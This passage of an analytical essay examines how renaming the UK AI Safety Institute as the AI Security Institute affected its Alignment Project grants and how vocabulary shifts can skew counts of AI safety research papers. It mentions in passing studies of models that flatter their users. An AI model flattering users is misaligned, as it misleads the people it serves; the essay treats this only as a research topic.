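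The institute's largest grant programme under the new name was for alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million, more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. Over 800 applicants competed for 60 grants. The word "security" therefore seems not to have determined where most of the money went, since Kyle had stressed weapons, hacking and crime when he announced the name.

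Canada's and Australia's institutes, which still have "Safety" in their names, also helped to pay for the programme, so institutes with different labels were supporting the same research. But the British institute didn't choose the subject entirely alone, because much of the money came from others, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The programme's future also seems to have little to do with labels. The AI Security Institute had said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Private money may matter more in future. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than four times the value of the Alignment Project.

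Judging by the British grants, framing had some influence on how officials described their programmes and much less on what they paid for. The October 2026 budget fits the risk-driven view better, and the mix of funders behind the Alignment Project suggests that institutions with money could sustain research on a subject whatever its official label.

### The same work in new words

Even a clear change in grants might not mean a change in research, because researchers can describe the same project in a funder's preferred terms. In its official notice for *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from acting in ways that threaten "our collective security". A researcher who already trains models to follow instructions could probably apply by adding a sentence about security to an existing proposal.

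Relabelling can also mislead people who count papers by their vocabulary. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives each paper a score based on lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms:

score = safety terms ÷ (safety terms + ethics terms)

A paper with four ethics terms and no safety terms scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. If its authors replace two of the four with safety terms, it scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and counts as mixed. If they replace all four, it scores 1 and counts as pure safety, although the experiment is the same. The study also had a language model check that each paper was relevant, but this wouldn't catch a change of vocabulary in a relevant paper.

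Research counts also depend on how the people counting classify each paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* put several papers on persuasion and on models that flatter their users under alignment and other headings, so it had to list them separately. A reader who looked only at the main categories would have underestimated how much companies published on persuasion.

The difference between the two largest counts may be a sign of relabelling. Under the wide definition in *Brainrot*, safety's share of papers grew by about a third between 2022 and 2025. Under Silva's narrow definition, it more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. This difference would appear if researchers who had always worked on reliability began to present their work as frontier safety. It would also appear if they had actually switched from testing small image classifiers to testing large language models, as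 many did. The studies also cover somewhat different conferences, so the comparison can't settle which explanation is right.

A better test would follow the same researchers over time and compare the data, methods and earlier work they used before and after their vocabulary changed. Specialists could also sort abstracts with words such as "safety", "security" and "ethics" removed. If they put the old and new papers in the same groups, the change was mostly in wording. None of the four studies used either method.

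For grants, the most useful records would be all applications to the British institute from October 2024 and March 2025, including the rejected ones, with the reviewers' scores. If applicants proposed much the same projects under both calls and reviewers favoured the same ones, the new category changed little except the wording. If good proposals on misinformation scored well in October and badly in March, the new category redirected the money. If hardly anyone submitted such a proposal in March, the category had its effect earlier, when researchers read the call and decided not to apply.
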